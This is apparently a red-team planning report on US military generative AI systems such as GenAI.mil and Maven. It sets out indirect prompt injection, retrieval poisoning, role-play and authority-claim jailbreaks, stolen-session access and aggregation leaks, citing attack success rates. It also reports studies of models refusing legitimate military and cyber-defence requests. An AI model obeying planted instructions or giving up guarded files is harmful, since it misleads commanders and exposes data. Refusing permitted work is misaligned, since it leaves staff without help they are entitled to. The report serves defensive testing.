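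Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that on September 22 James Mazol, a senior research official, repeated the figure of 1.7 million total users and estimated that half a million people used the platform nearly every day. About a day later, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number of users, so either Mazol had an old total or the two officials were counting different things. Even at the lower estimate of half a million daily users, rare faults matter. If each user holds one conversation a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 50 times a day.

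The most specific public account of security testing comes from one unnamed former official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), who calls preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". DISA builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February and took until the end of August. That sounds like serious testing of the environment, but the search feature can bring in a hostile web page without a break-in, and the account doesn't cover whether anyone tested for that.

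Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, has called authorization a bottleneck. He said it can take up to 18 months to get from a first request to industry to an authorization, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). His office is trying out AI to shorten the process, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quotes him saying that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks. Faster paperwork would help offices that wait months for a signature, but the official who signs would not learn from it whether a planted web page can steer Gemini.

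The department also plans to take commercial models to higher classification levels. Mazol named the Secret and Top Secret networks and special access programs, which restrict information even among people with the right clearance. Accounts differ on how far this has gone. Edwards describes companies' tools on GenAI.mil running at IL6 and IL7 (officials seem to use "IL7" for networks above Secret). NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* describes the IL6 and IL7 work, announced in May 2026, as a separate effort, and quotes no official who puts GenAI.mil above IL5. NOTUS's version fits the department's own releases better. It is unclear whether a classified version would include web search. Without it, a major route for outside text would close.

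### The agents that staff build themselves

In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. Users describe the assistant they want in ordinary language and the software builds it, so they don't need to program. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) suggests using Agent Designer for meeting notes, award submissions and project checklists. In the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, officials say the agents can perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared with a team.

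Staff had made about 100,000 of them by April 23, according to Jacob Glassman, an official who said it had taken two weeks. In July Stanley was still citing "more than 100,000", so either the pace had slowed or the count had not been updated.

Most of these are probably not agents in the sense used here. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor supporting the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the builder some months after GenAI.mil launched and compared it to a customizable chatbot. His agent could read public sources and uploaded files, but it couldn't open his email or the department's shared SharePoint sites, or send anything, even to him. If that is still true, a tester can give Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) low priority and keep indirect injection and retrieval poisoning near the top of the list.

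His review describes an agent he had set up to write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. Nobody asks for the brief on the day, which changes the choice of catalog entry. An instruction on a page the agent reads would fit the "triggered" form of prompt injection (AML.T0051.002).

GenAI.mil also changes quickly enough to make a test out of date. In January 2026, Rugge and Schaeffer complained in *A first look at GenAI.mil* that users had to upload their files again for every query and that there was no application programming interface (API) for connecting other software. By the time of the second review there was an API, though users reported frequent connection errors. An API moves part of the risk into the software that units connect to it. For example, a unit could write a program that passes supply messages to Gemini and files whatever comes back. The order tool would then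 be in the unit's program, where a tester who used only the GenAI.mil website would not see it.

The second review also found no memory between sessions, which would rule out memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000). ChatGPT Mil has since added projects that keep files and conversations together, so a tester would have to check again.

Testing 100,000 agents one at a time, at an hour each, would take one person about 50 working years. It makes more sense to attack the limits that the builder puts on every agent, such as a block on sending email, and then test a sample chosen by what the agents read and how many people share them.

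The CDAO has set up the GenAI.mil Task Force to increase adoption of these tools. Collins (2026), in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*, describes it as a 180-day pilot, announced in May 2026, that places technical experts in operational units. Captains Anthony McHugh of the Air Force and Ryan Hetrick of the Army lead it. Collins mentions no testing role for the task force.

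### Planning

The Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge in March 2025, with Scale AI as the main contractor and Anduril and Microsoft among its partners. The unit intended it first for planners at the headquarters that direct US forces in the Pacific and Europe, who would use language-model agents with simulations and wargames to draft and compare courses of action. Work of this kind is largely classified, so the system presumably runs on a classified network. It is unclear how widely planners use it, which documents it searches and what its testers found.

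The main worry in such a system is probably a wrong plan, and an attacker might cause one without planting any instructions. Suppose a false report says that a port can unload ten ships a day when it can unload four. An agent could pass that number to a simulation, which would then show that a bad plan works, even though the simulation itself has no errors. The closest ATLAS entry is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), as it was for the contractor's false claim about pumps.

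There is better evidence that planners use GenAI.mil. The department told Congress in May 2026 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise covering the US Southern Command region. Military Times reports that nine writers finished in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. The comparison does not measure the order's quality. With so few writers, there were also far fewer people who might have noticed a wrong port during drafting.

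### Intelligence: language models in Maven

Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir, is the software that US commands use to combine intelligence on one map and to choose and strike targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025, and Harper reported more than 100,000 in September 2026. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

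Most of the AI in that figure is computer vision, which finds vehicles and buildings in images. Language models came later, and CSIS learned about them partly from unpublished Palantir documents:

- Maven Threads lets users analyze documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants equipped with an organization's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic is for building functions that run on a language model, without writing code.
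- Machine-Assisted Disclosure helps staff decide what intelligence to share with allies. It includes a policy library that uses a language model, and it can automatically send approved products to partner networks.

Intelligence staff have to read what adversaries write, so Maven's users can't keep all outside text away from the model. A captured document that an analyst uploads to Threads may contain text written to manipulate the model. The disclosure tool also deserves early attention because it can send information out. CSIS does not say that the language model decides what to release. If the model only looks up policy, an attacker could at most mislead the officer who makes that decision.

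CSIS reports that users validate the labels computer vision puts on images and that a person orders the strike. It doesn't describe an equivalent check on a language model's summary. An officer can compare a labeled truck with the picture, but checking a summary of 40 reports means reading at least some of them.

The model Maven uses is changing. Maven works on classified networks, where Claude has supplied its language-model functions. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their defense products. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's action in August 2026. It isn't clear which model Maven will end up using or whether earlier red-team results will still apply to it.

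Little is public about Maven's testing. In a March 9, 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a formal acquisition program. According to Bloomberg (2026), he expected the change to enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards. That suggests the standards were at best incomplete while commanders were already using the system in a war, although it does not rule out earlier testing.

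### Logistics and staff work

No public system matches the sustainment assistant, but its parts exist separately. An OpenAI official told Nextgov that military logisticians might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transportation requirements. Stanley wants Maven to take in supply-chain and readiness data, partly because the war with Iran showed that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions.

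The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions a year, is preparing its supply-chain data for AI. Its chief information officer wants to replace many systems with one authoritative source, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). This would remove the contradictions between old databases, but also some chances to notice a false entry by comparing them.

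An AI system can reveal sensitive information by combining data, even without an attacker. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example at a conference that MeriTalk covered. An AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment information, all properly protected. A user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system answers with an assessment of military weakness that none of the documents contained. The sustainment assistant reads some of the same material, so a tester should ask it Lee's question.

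Hetrick's task force built the best-publicized agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. He said it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, but he didn't name the task, the data or the tools. His group builds on GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform, so the agent's impact level is also uncertain.

The Spot Report Agent, which the same team built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Whoever approves those reports presumably has much less time to check them.

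Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for Army recruiters, is easier to assess. It answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated collection of approved guidance, so attackers can't reach it through the open web or strangers' email. Their two main routes are typing into the chat window and getting a false page past the collection's curators. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) describes an AI help desk the Army has added for the system that manages its budget and supply chain. A tester would want to know whether the help desk only explains that system or can also change its records.

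Army Cyber Command, which is building agents to operate, defend and attack networks, has been the clearest about human approval. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also expects to let agents do more on their own as they prove reliable.

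### What each system reads and what it can change

Each column in the table points to catalog entries. Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) applies to systems that read outside text, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) to those with a retrieval store, and tool invocation (AML.T0053) and exfiltration (AML.T0086) to those that can write or send. The last column bears on OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). "Unknown" means that public accounts don't give the answer. A red team with access should fill in those cells before it chooses attacks.

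| System | Does outside text reach the model? | Is there a retrieval store? | Can it write or send? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT (closed December 2025) | Yes, in uploaded files | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| CamoGPT | Not from the web when the Army described it; documents unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GenAI.mil chat | Yes, from web search and uploads | Yes, users' files and a policy collection | No sending tool described; connected software unknown | The user, who decides what to do with the answer |
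| Agents built on GenAI.mil | Yes, from public sources and uploads | Yes, uploaded reference documents | Could not send email in early 2026; unknown since | The user, but scheduled runs start without one |
| Thunderforge | Unknown | Unknown | Drafts plans; anything further unknown | Planners, presumably; details unknown |
| Language models in Maven | Yes, in uploaded documents | Assistants hold an organization's information; form unknown | Maven can send products and strike orders; whether a language model can trigger this is unknown | A person orders strikes; checks on language-model output unknown |
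| Agent built with the 101st Airborne | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff Sgt. Star | Only if it gets past the curators | Yes, curated | Unknown | Curators approve the sources; the recruiter acts on the answer |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A human in the loop for all work, as of October 2026 |
| The sustainment assistant (invented) | Yes, in email, reports and web pages | Yes | Yes, drafts orders and sends messages | The supply officer signs orders |

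## Whether jailbreaks matter when every user is cleared

Whether jailbreaks matter when every user is cleared depends on whether ordinary software or the model itself decides what a user may see and do. Only people with an access card can use GenAI.mil, and the sustainment assistant would admit only staff whom the depot has authorized. Since the attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, a program manager could reasonably ask why a red team should spend time on jailbreaks. However, vetted people have leaked secrets before, and thieves steal accounts.

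### The case for giving jailbreaks low priority

A children's homework helper needs protection from jailbreaks because anyone might use it, including the children its rules protect. At a military depot where every user is cleared, an officer who gets the assistant to swear wastes a few minutes and leaves a record under her own name, but gives no enemy an advantage.

Cleared users don't gain much from more dangerous text either. An ammunition technician already has the official manual on the explosives he handles. MITRE notes that people share jailbroken and "uncensored" models on public registries, so someone who wants a forbidden recipe can download a model at home, where the department keeps no log. This argument is weaker if the department's model is much more capable than the public ones, because its forbidden answers may be better. A tester should still check the few subjects, such as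 biological weapons, where a good answer could help someone kill large numbers of people.

Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. A bomb-disposal technician has to ask how a bomb is wired, and an intelligence analyst has to ask how a terrorist cell raises money. If the model refuses, they will reword the question until it answers, which is a mild form of jailbreaking. An office that treats every such attempt as hostile will spend its time investigating people who were doing their jobs.

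### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that troops commonly ask and that models were likely to refuse. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged whether each flagged response was a refusal, an evasion or an admission that the tested model lacked the information.

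| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining responses were evasive, blank or short of information. Blank responses were most common with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and probably came from filters around the model that a vendor could remove fairly easily for a military customer.

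An officer wouldn't see refusal rates this high in normal use, because the veterans chose questions likely to draw a refusal. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. They released only a machine-written set of questions, so outsiders can't judge whether all 221 are as legitimate as the team believes. They also tested the commercial versions of these models, and the government versions on GenAI.mil may behave differently. But none of this explains why Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 100 of the questions and GPT-5.2 about 9.

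EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with extra military training, answered no more of the questions than the original did. The team then used a method called abliteration to reduce refusals. It records the model's internal activity on sets of harmful and harmless requests, takes the average difference, and edits the weights to suppress activity in the direction of that difference. Afterward the model answered 69.5 percent of the questions, and its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2 percent. Raising the answer rate to 93 percent lowered those scores by an average of 14 percent, with drops of 9 percent in logistics and 20 percent in ground maintenance. That would be a bad choice for a repair depot, where routine questions about parts probably draw few refusals.

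ATLAS lists this kind of weight editing as a form of jailbreak, though EdgeRunner did it to its own model.

Models also refuse legitimate requests from cyber defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams sent to three models from 2024 while defending networks in a national competition. Every request came from a sanctioned exercise, but the models refused or gave watered-down help in 12.2 percent of cases. That rate was 43.8 percent for requests about hardening a system against attack, while the models refused none of the requests to analyze logs.

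Refusals rose from 11.6 to 21.8 percent when students told the model that they were on the defending team or had authorization. When the researchers reworded the kind of request that had been refused to leave out the claim, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. This suggests that the increase didn't arise only because students mentioned their authority when asking for something alarming. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too. Newer models may behave differently. A depot that adds "all users are cleared" to its system prompt should therefore check whether the line reduces refusals, and should remember that the model can't verify it.

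### Models that vendors built to refuse less

In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of models for US agencies that work on classified networks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, lists as an advantage that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information." Anthropic gives no refusal rates and says the models went through the same safety testing as its others.

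The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was an early draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, retracted this within hours, and later said it was not final. The document is good evidence that someone at the Pentagon wanted such a model, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one. OpenAI's later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

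A red team has to know which refusals the office asked the vendor to remove, because a tester who gets text the model was meant to produce hasn't found a flaw. FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the refusals that keep troops from doing their mission and would keep many other safety behaviors, so even an office that follows their advice needs a written list of what its model must still refuse. The office should also be wary of using a model's refusals to keep one user's documents from another, because those refusals are learned tendencies too, and the vendor may have weakened them while removing others.

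### Insiders, stolen accounts and outside text

A clearance means that the department trusts a person with information up to a certain level. To see a particular piece of that information, the person must also need it for their job, a requirement called need to know. A mechanic and an investigator at a depot may hold the same clearance, but only the investigator should read the file on who has been stealing parts.

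Jack Teixeira, a technology specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified intelligence reports on the chat service Discord. In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He used his ordinary access to a classified network and needed no jailbreak. But if that network had included an AI assistant that could search more widely than he could, he would have had a reason to try to jailbreak it.

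Such people are rare, but the department is large. According to Lopez, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil as a platform for "every member of the Department of War." The Foreign Policy In Focus opinion piece *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* correctly points out that more users also mean more credentials for a foreign service to steal, though it gives no figures on thefts.

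On June 30, MITRE added an entry to *ATLAS* (2026) for one way to do this, Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001). After a person logs in, a website typically stores a small file called a cookie in the browser so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the cookie can use the site as that person while the session lasts, and may get around a second login factor because the real user has already supplied it. MITRE lists chat histories, agent control panels and retrieval systems among the things a thief could reach. The entry's platform field contains only "Predictive AI", so a tester who filtered the catalog for generative or agentic systems would miss it. At the depot, a tester could copy a session from one computer to another and see whether the assistant accepts it.

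A thief who knows little about the depot can use the assistant to learn more. He can ask which tools the assistant has, a technique listed in ATLAS as Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084). With the victim's login tokens, he might also be able to delete or edit the chat history afterward (AML.T0092), so testers should check whether the depot keeps a separate log of the chats.

Indirect prompt injection lets an outsider without an account write a document that affects the model as a user's prompt would, so vetting users does not vet everyone whose words reach the model. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security who served in an Israeli military cyber unit, told Defense News that a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks." The attacker can also use jailbreak methods, such as role play, in the injected text if the first attempt fails.

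The argument that jailbreaks matter less when every user is cleared mostly concerns jailbreaks used for defense evasion, where the attacker wants text the model is supposed to withhold. MITRE also lists jailbreaks under privilege escalation, which it defines to include gaining an account that can perform a specific function. Authority to draft a transfer order is one such permission.

### Where the system checks permissions

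*Permit* (2026) contrasts access rules enforced outside a model with control over what the model generates. Retrieval systems often enforce these rules with separate software that filters the documents a search returns or removes sensitive fields from the finished answer.

Filtering documents before they reach the model is the stronger of these two outside checks, because the model never receives the forbidden passage and no prompt can get it out. If the software only edits the answer, the model has already read the passage, and a user could ask the model to translate or encode it so that the software fails to recognize it.

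An office can also leave the decision to the model. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took two public collections of questions about databases and defined four roles for each database, ranging from full read access to very little. Given a question and a role's permissions, the model had to write the database query or refuse. In the larger collection, GPT-4o-mini working alone and without examples refused 76 percent of forbidden requests. That rose to 95 percent when a second model checked the query against the permissions before the database ran it. Longer and more complicated policies made every arrangement less reliable.

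The models in these tests failed on ordinary questions, without anyone attacking them. All four were small or are now old, and the best current models would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues produced their answer key with ordinary software, which compared the tables and columns each question needed with those the role could read. An office that can write such a check doesn't need a model to decide on access, and no prompt can make the check grant an exception.

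Training a model to respect roles doesn't remove the problem, because users will try to talk it out of its restrictions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes three kinds of jailbreak: claiming higher authority, inserting a false role into the prompt, and commanding the model to override the restriction. A curious mechanic could try all three in a few minutes. They are a sensible place to start when red-teaming a model that controls access.

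### The sustainment assistant in two designs

Suppose the investigator's file on missing parts sits in the depot's shared drive. A mechanic wants to read it and to send himself some pumps, so he types a long role play in which he is the base commander.

In one design, software enforces access by running the search with the mechanic's own permissions, so the file never enters the model's input. The model may comply and write something that looks like a summary of the investigation, but the content would be invented. It may also call the order tool, which rejects the call because the mechanic's account isn't a supply officer's. The mechanic gets only text he could have written himself. The red team might report that the assistant can produce a convincing false summary, which is a minor fault.

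In the other design, the assistant uses a single service account that can open every folder and draft any order. The system prompt tells the model to show the investigator's file only to the investigator and to accept order requests only from supply officers. If the same role play succeeds, the mechanic reads the real file and the assistant creates a real draft order. The red team should report this as an access breach, as it would if he had opened the folder with someone else's password. The breach may also be harder to trace, because the shared drive's log would list the assistant's account instead of the mechanic's unless the developers record both.

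Developers may not know which design they have, particularly if they assembled the assistant from commercial parts. Testers can find out by asking the same question from two accounts with different permissions and reading what the search placed in the model's input each time. If the investigator's file appears in the mechanic's input, the system relies on the model to protect the file, even if the model withheld it that time. Testers can check each tool the same way. Many systems will be mixed, for example with a filtered search but a message tool that only the system prompt restricts, so testers need to check every restriction.

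Enforcing access in software doesn't stop an attacker who acts with a legitimate user's permissions. If the contractor's email makes the assistant draft an order while the supply officer is logged in, the order tool accepts the call because the officer's permissions are valid. Caspi advises limiting what both the assistant and the user can reach. He compared an attack on an organization that restricts its models' data this way to an insider stuck in one room.

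### Classification by aggregation

A user can sometimes get a secret by asking an ordinary question, because the answer combines documents that are not secret. US classification policy has long covered this. Executive Order 13292, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists and since replaced, allowed a compilation of unclassified items to be classified if it revealed an association that met the standard for classification and that the separate items didn't reveal. Because the Navy transmits and stores so much data, it has told the people who classify its information to consider such compilations when they update their guides.

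At a conference in February 2024, Captain Lugo, the commander of Task Force Lima, said he could not yet officially call aggregation by language models a problem but could "theorize pretty confidently" that unclassified data can add up to something classified (DefenseScoop, *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, 2024). Details that each seem harmless might together show where a unit will be and when, and he thought maintenance manuals could be combined in a similar way. People could do this before language models existed, but a model does it much faster and with far more material. Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust that the result was true.

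He was writing a classification guide, which he considered necessary for finishing the task force's work. When the task force closed that December, the CDAO still listed classification by aggregation among the concerns that needed research.

Civilian researchers call this the mosaic effect. In an example from *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), someone posts a masked acceptance email from a 2025 security conference and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post they praise the food near campus, and the site displays the city. An agent can narrow down who the person is by comparing these posts with the conference's public list of papers, although no single source contains the answer.

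None of this requires a jailbreak. The supply officer may read the stock records, maintenance reports and transfer orders. If she asks the assistant which squadron will have the most aircraft grounded next month, the search returns only documents she may open, so the access check passes. Safety training doesn't teach the model to refuse routine planning questions. The answer might still be classified Secret, and the department has approved the system only for IL5. Nobody has deliberately broken a rule, and a thief using her account could ask the same question.

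A model could therefore resist every jailbreak in testing and still pose this risk. To test for it, the red team needs a specialist who knows the classification rules for the depot's work. The specialist writes questions whose correct answers would be sensitive, a tester asks them from an ordinary account, and the specialist judges the answers. The red team should also check each answer against the real figures, because a wrong forecast gives an enemy nothing reliable, though it could still mislead the officer.

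### How much time to spend

The table shows what a jailbreak adds to what each attacker can already do.

| Attacker | What the attacker has without a jailbreak | What a jailbreak adds if software enforces access | What a jailbreak adds if the model guards access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | The documents and tools the job allows | Forbidden text, mostly harmless | Files the user has no need to know |
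| Malicious insider | The same, plus sensitive answers assembled from permitted documents | Text that an uncensored model at home could also supply | Other people's files and tools, possibly without a clear record of who asked |
| Thief with a stolen account | Whatever the account's owner can see and do while the session lasts | Very little | Whatever the assistant's own account can reach |
| Outside author of a document | Possibly the reader's documents and tools, through indirect injection | A better chance that the model obeys, but no permission beyond the reader's | Documents and tools beyond the reader's own |

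For a five-day test of the sustainment assistant, a reasonable rule is to spend the first half day finding out what enforces each restriction. If software enforces all of them, jailbreak testing should take no more than another half day, mainly on mass-casualty subjects and anything else on the office's list of required refusals. If even one important restriction is enforced only by the model, jailbreak testing should take about two days, mostly on the restrictions that protect the most sensitive files and the most powerful tools. In either case, aggregation should get half a day, and the remaining time should go to planted instructions and the tools.

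These proportions are a judgment, and a team with a different system should adjust them. Before spending the two days, the team should ask the owner whether developers can move the check into software. If they can do that before the test begins, the testers need only confirm that the new check works.

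## Testing for instructions planted in documents and retrieval stores

Outsiders without clearances write much of what a model reads. To test what one of them could achieve, a red team traces a planted document from its author toward the user's screen and finds where it stops.

### How outside text reaches a cleared user's model

Suppose an analyst at a headquarters uses an assistant that searches several years of reports on roads and bridges abroad. A foreign intelligence service wants her to believe that a weak bridge can carry tanks.

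1. The service writes something that the headquarters is likely to collect, such as an article on a local news site, an email from a supplier, or a letter left where troops will capture it.
2. Staff or software copy the document into a shared folder that the assistant searches.
3. Weeks later the analyst asks about the bridge. The search picks the closest passages, often five or ten, and one of them comes from the planted document.
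4. The model writes its answer from those passages.

The last step can fail in two ways. The model may repeat a false claim from the article, such as that the bridge carries 60 tons. Or it may obey an instruction in the article, such as a line asking any software that reads it to leave out reports of a cracked pier.

Testers should distinguish planted false statements from planted instructions. A filter that caught every instruction would still miss the 60-ton figure, because it appears in an ordinary statement. The analyst's assessment would then be wrong even though the model did what she asked. A planted instruction that the model obeys can make it call a tool, or bias its answer even if every sentence in the answer is true.

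Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves. If a user opened a web page beside the chatbot, hidden text on the page could steer the chatbot's replies. They treated manipulated summaries as a separate harm from data theft. They also found that a model steered toward a false claim might search for evidence to support it. They argued that the risk is greater when the user can't easily check the answer, for example because the source is very long or in another language. Intelligence analysts often work with both kinds of source. The study showed that these attacks were possible with the models of 2023 but did not measure how often they would work.

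### The military channels

Text from outsiders can reach the department's models through at least five channels. The last column lists typical checks, which a tester should confirm for each system.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What happens before the model reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web-grounded search | Anyone whose page the search engine ranks highly | Little beyond the ranking itself |
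| Open-source intelligence, such as news and social media | Anyone | Analysts or software select it and often translate it |
| Contractor correspondence | Contractors, and anyone who has taken over a contractor's account | Mail filters look for spam and malware |
| Partner reporting | Allied staff and, indirectly, their sources | The partner reviews it by its own rules |
| Material moved from a lower to a higher classification network | Whoever wrote the original | Software checks file types and malware, and sometimes a person reviews it |

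People already plant instructions in documents that they expect software to read. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes hidden instructions in research preprints, in a court filing and in about 1 percent of 196,682 résumés. A contractor has a similar motive to a job applicant, and more money at stake, when an assistant will summarize its bid or delivery report.

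There is much less public evidence about attacks by states. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's survey of published cases, includes two real incidents of indirect injection. In one, 31 companies had put prompts behind "summarize with AI" buttons so that users' assistants would remember the companies favorably. For poisoned knowledge bases, Intrinsec found two research demonstrations and no real incident. It also notes that analysts can rarely say with confidence who carried out an attack on a language model.

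Web search is the easiest channel for an attacker to write to. If GenAI.mil's Gemini uses saved copies of search results, as BGR reported, a hostile page might keep influencing answers after its host takes it down.

The transfer from a lower to a higher network is easy to overlook because the checks on it screen for malicious code, not false statements. Once planted text is on a Secret network, it sits beside reports by cleared staff and may look as reliable as they do. The classified network limits what an obeyed instruction can achieve, since stolen data has no easy route back to the attacker, but it doesn't protect against a false claim about a bridge. Red teams on classified systems should therefore spend more of their time on false claims, unless the system can send products to partners, as Maven can.

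Each person who handles the text also changes it. A translator summarizing a captured letter would probably drop a strange line addressed to software but keep the figure for the bridge. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* similarly recommends rephrasing outside content before a system stores it. This can break a planted instruction, but a good paraphrase will still contain any false claim in the original.

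### Whether the search returns the planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) separates two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The search must return it for the attacker's chosen question, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. The conditions can conflict, because a text that merely copied the question would rank very highly but wouldn't lead the model to that answer. In the paper's best-known test, the researchers added five texts per question to a collection of about 2.68 million passages and got the false answer 97 percent of the time, even though the attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model.

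The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and five planted texts could fill all five places in the model's input, leaving it no true passage to compare. A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that one planted text could be enough.

Planted instructions are harder to get retrieved than planted claims. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile instruction per question in 11 public document collections and checked whether it appeared in the first five search results. An ordinary instruction never did. When the researchers added a few words tuned to the search software, the instruction appeared nearly every time in most collections, and the tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

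The size of a collection made no visible difference to the result, but collections with many documents close to the question were harder to poison. At the depot, a question about a rare valve with two documents in the store would be easier to poison than one about hydraulic pumps with two hundred. The tuning also depended on knowing or guessing which embedding model (the software that turns text into numbers for the search) the system used. Text tuned on one small open model was retrieved only 10 percent of the time on an OpenAI model.

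Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one false passage per question among the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages that Zou and colleagues had used. The false passages were written in plain encyclopedia style without tuning, and the search returned them in its first ten results 61.5 percent of the time. This probably differs from Chang's result because a false statement about a bridge resembles a question about that bridge, while an instruction to ignore other sources doesn't resemble any question an analyst would ask.

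For some requests, planted text doesn't face this competition. Chang and colleagues criticize earlier experiments in which the user asked about the "latest email", because the model was then certain to read the planted text. That criticism is fair if the experiments are meant to estimate risk in general, but the supply officer at the depot asks for a summary of the morning's email every day, and nearly every planted email reaches the model through that request.

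*SearchInject* (2026) shows the opposite gap. All 104 planted instructions reached the first five results, but the researchers could not confirm that either of two small models had obeyed one. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the models answered only 38 to 52 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and some replies looked like successful attacks but lacked the requested change to the text. A model may be too weak to carry out an attacker's instruction, and the depot would lose that protection when it upgraded to a stronger model.

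### Whether the model repeats a false claim

Korn's experiment is useful because it measures each stage of the attack. It tested GPT-5-mini on 921 questions for which the search normally finds a correct source. In an ordinary retrieval system, the search returned the plain false passage for 61.5 percent of questions, and the model gave the false answer in 52.1 percent of those cases. Overall, the model gave the false answer to 32.8 percent of questions. Multiplying the two rates gives 32.0 percent, and the small difference presumably comes from questions where the model gave the false answer without seeing the planted passage.

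Korn then used passages written to rank highly and to cast doubt on the correct sources. The search returned these almost every time. He measured success on questions that each system had answered correctly beforehand:

| Design of the system | How it uses the documents | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Reads ten passages once | 81.9% |
| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each and argue | 45.5% |
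| Agent | Searches again when it chooses to | 43.8% |
| Recursive | Works through about 2,600 passages in pieces | 24.4% |

The debate system was a poor reconstruction that often failed to answer even without an attack, so its figure is the least reliable. The experiment can't show whether the recursive system did well because it compared sources better or only because 2,600 other passages outnumbered the one false one. The ordinary system warned the user of a contradiction in at most 7.5 percent of its answers, and the true figure is probably about half that.

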